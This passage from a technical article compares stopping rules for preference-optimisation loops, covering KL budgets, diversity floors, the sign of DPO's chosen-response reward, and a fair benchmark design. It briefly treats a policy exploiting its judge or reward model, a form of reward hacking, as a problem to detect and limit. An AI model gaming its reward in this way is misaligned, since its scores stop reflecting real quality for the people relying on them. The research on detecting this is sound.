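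The starting model should be among the candidates. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. DPO converged, but the resulting model was less accurate on benchmarks than the starting model, so a rule that had to pick a checkpoint from that run could easily have kept a worse model. The developers fixed the problem by switching off two mechanisms that balance work between the subnetworks.

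An independent judge can miss mode collapse if it reads only one answer per prompt, because it cannot tell a policy that produces ten good bakery names from a policy that produces only one.

### A KL budget

A team can also stop when the policy's KL divergence from the initial model reaches a set limit. This directly restricts how far the policy can exploit the judge, but someone has to choose the limit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate it to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

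$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, would roughly double the budget and raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

Their experiments supported the predicted effect of $M$. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak reward when labels had no noise. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. In a preference loop with a fixed reward model, $M$ stays the same no matter how many pairs the loop produces, so extra rounds don't justify a larger budget.

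A KL divergence limit that suits one method may be much too low or too high for another. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers, the most Aouad and colleagues tried, gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' PPO experiment, gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. In later rounds, with retrained reward models, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the fine-tuned model.

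The budget a prompt needs also depends on its difficulty. Under two-score tilting, moving from 1% good answers to 100% takes 4.6 nats, while moving from 50% to 100% takes only 0.7. An average budget over both kinds of prompt could be too tight for the first and have no effect on the second.

### A floor on diversity

A diversity floor rules out any checkpoint whose answers have become too alike. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early evidence for this kind of signal. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on fixed preference data. A wider difference between chosen and rejected log-probabilities did not reliably improve the models, and under DPO and IPO very wide differences came with lower win rates. The win rate often began to fall at about the same time as the entropy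 over the ten most likely next tokens, so they suggest stopping training when this entropy falls below a threshold.

In their runs, though, the number of distinct word sequences across answers kept rising while entropy and quality fell, because the models were using less relevant or nonsensical words. This differs from ordinary mode collapse, and a floor on distinct word sequences would never have stopped these runs. Under a different loss, entropy kept rising while quality fell, so an entropy floor would not have detected that failure either.

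The diversity floor works better alongside an independent judge, because the judge can filter out nonsense while the floor rules out a policy that repeats one excellent answer. A team could discard the checkpoints that give too few different good answers, then keep the one the judge scores highest. The threshold depends on the use, since a maths tutor may need only one correct method while a naming tool needs many names.

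### The sign of the chosen response's reward

The implicit reward of the chosen response is positive if the policy makes that response more likely than the reference does. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found that the sign of this reward was a better guide than the margin or pair accuracy. The study used Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent on tau2-bench, a set of 375 simulated tasks in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the turn where they diverged. The successful attempt's action at that turn became the chosen response and the failed attempt's became the rejected one, which gave 161 pairs after filtering.

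Tang then trained 16 DPO configurations, drawn from four values of $\beta$, three learning rates and four training lengths. They covered only a third of the 48 possible combinations. The paper gives figures for three of them:

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Implicit margin | Pair accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall |
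| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

One of the two damaged models has the largest margin, and the accuracies barely differ. Tang reports that, of the 16 configurations, those with a positive chosen reward improved on the agent without DPO, while those with a negative chosen reward lost earlier abilities.

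The improvement was small. The average task score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 over three runs of each task, which is about one standard error if every run is an independent pass or fail. The training pairs and the test also used the same tasks, and Tang used the test scores to choose the best configuration. The damage in the other two configurations is more convincing, but it comes from one model and a single round on fixed pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence about the peak on fresh pairs.

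#### Why the sign can mislead

The sign depends heavily on who wrote the chosen responses. For answers sampled from the reference, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. If the chosen responses resemble typical reference answers, a healthy policy will fail the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an analysis that uses this kind of argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. That goes too far, because chosen responses are better than average and training can favour them, as Tang's best configuration did slightly.

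For answers sampled from the current policy, the average log-ratio is instead positive. The chosen reward on fresh pairs therefore stays positive on average as long as the policy tends to rank the chosen response higher. A policy that has collapsed onto "Tide and Rye" has a chosen reward well above zero because it writes that name far more often than the reference did, so the sign of the chosen reward can't be used to detect mode collapse on fresh pairs.

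Evidence from summarisation also counts against a strict cut-off at zero. In Rafailov and Chittepu's runs, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after a larger drop. Stopping at the first negative value would have missed the best models. The two findings are compatible if a moderate fall is harmless and a large one is a warning sign. A moderate fall may also matter less for summaries, where many wordings are good, than for an agent that must call one particular tool.

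### A fair test

Researchers could compare these rules without training a new model for each. They would run several loops to the end, save every checkpoint, and apply all the rules to the same saved checkpoints. Simple baselines should be included: the last checkpoint, a fixed number of rounds and the untrained model. If $Q_i$ is the quality of checkpoint $i$, the measure that Mahadik and colleagues used for training settings gives the loss from choosing it:

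$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{\max_j Q_j - Q_i}{\max_j Q_j - \min_j Q_j}.$$

In the two-score example, with training up to a tilt of 10 and quality defined as the share of good answers, the peak-margin rule has a regret of 0.40 when pairs are random and 0.05 when each pair is the best and worst of 64 answers.

The runs should vary the conditions most likely to change the ranking of the rules: the judge's noise and maximum score, the number of answers per prompt, the mix of easy and hard prompts, model size, and whether the reference resets. Each condition needs several random seeds, because a rule could do well in a single run by luck. The prompts used for choosing checkpoints must be separate from those used for the final scores. Those scores should come from human raters or from a judge that none of the rules has used.

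Measuring quality alone would favour late checkpoints, so the test also needs to count the different good answers to each prompt. The researchers should decide in advance how much weight to give variety, perhaps with one score for a user who wants a single answer and another for a user who wants ten. They should also train each selected checkpoint for a few more rounds, since Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that an over-optimised policy may not recover. They should then replay each rule with a patience limit to see how often the limit would have stopped the run before the checkpoint that the rule would otherwise have selected.
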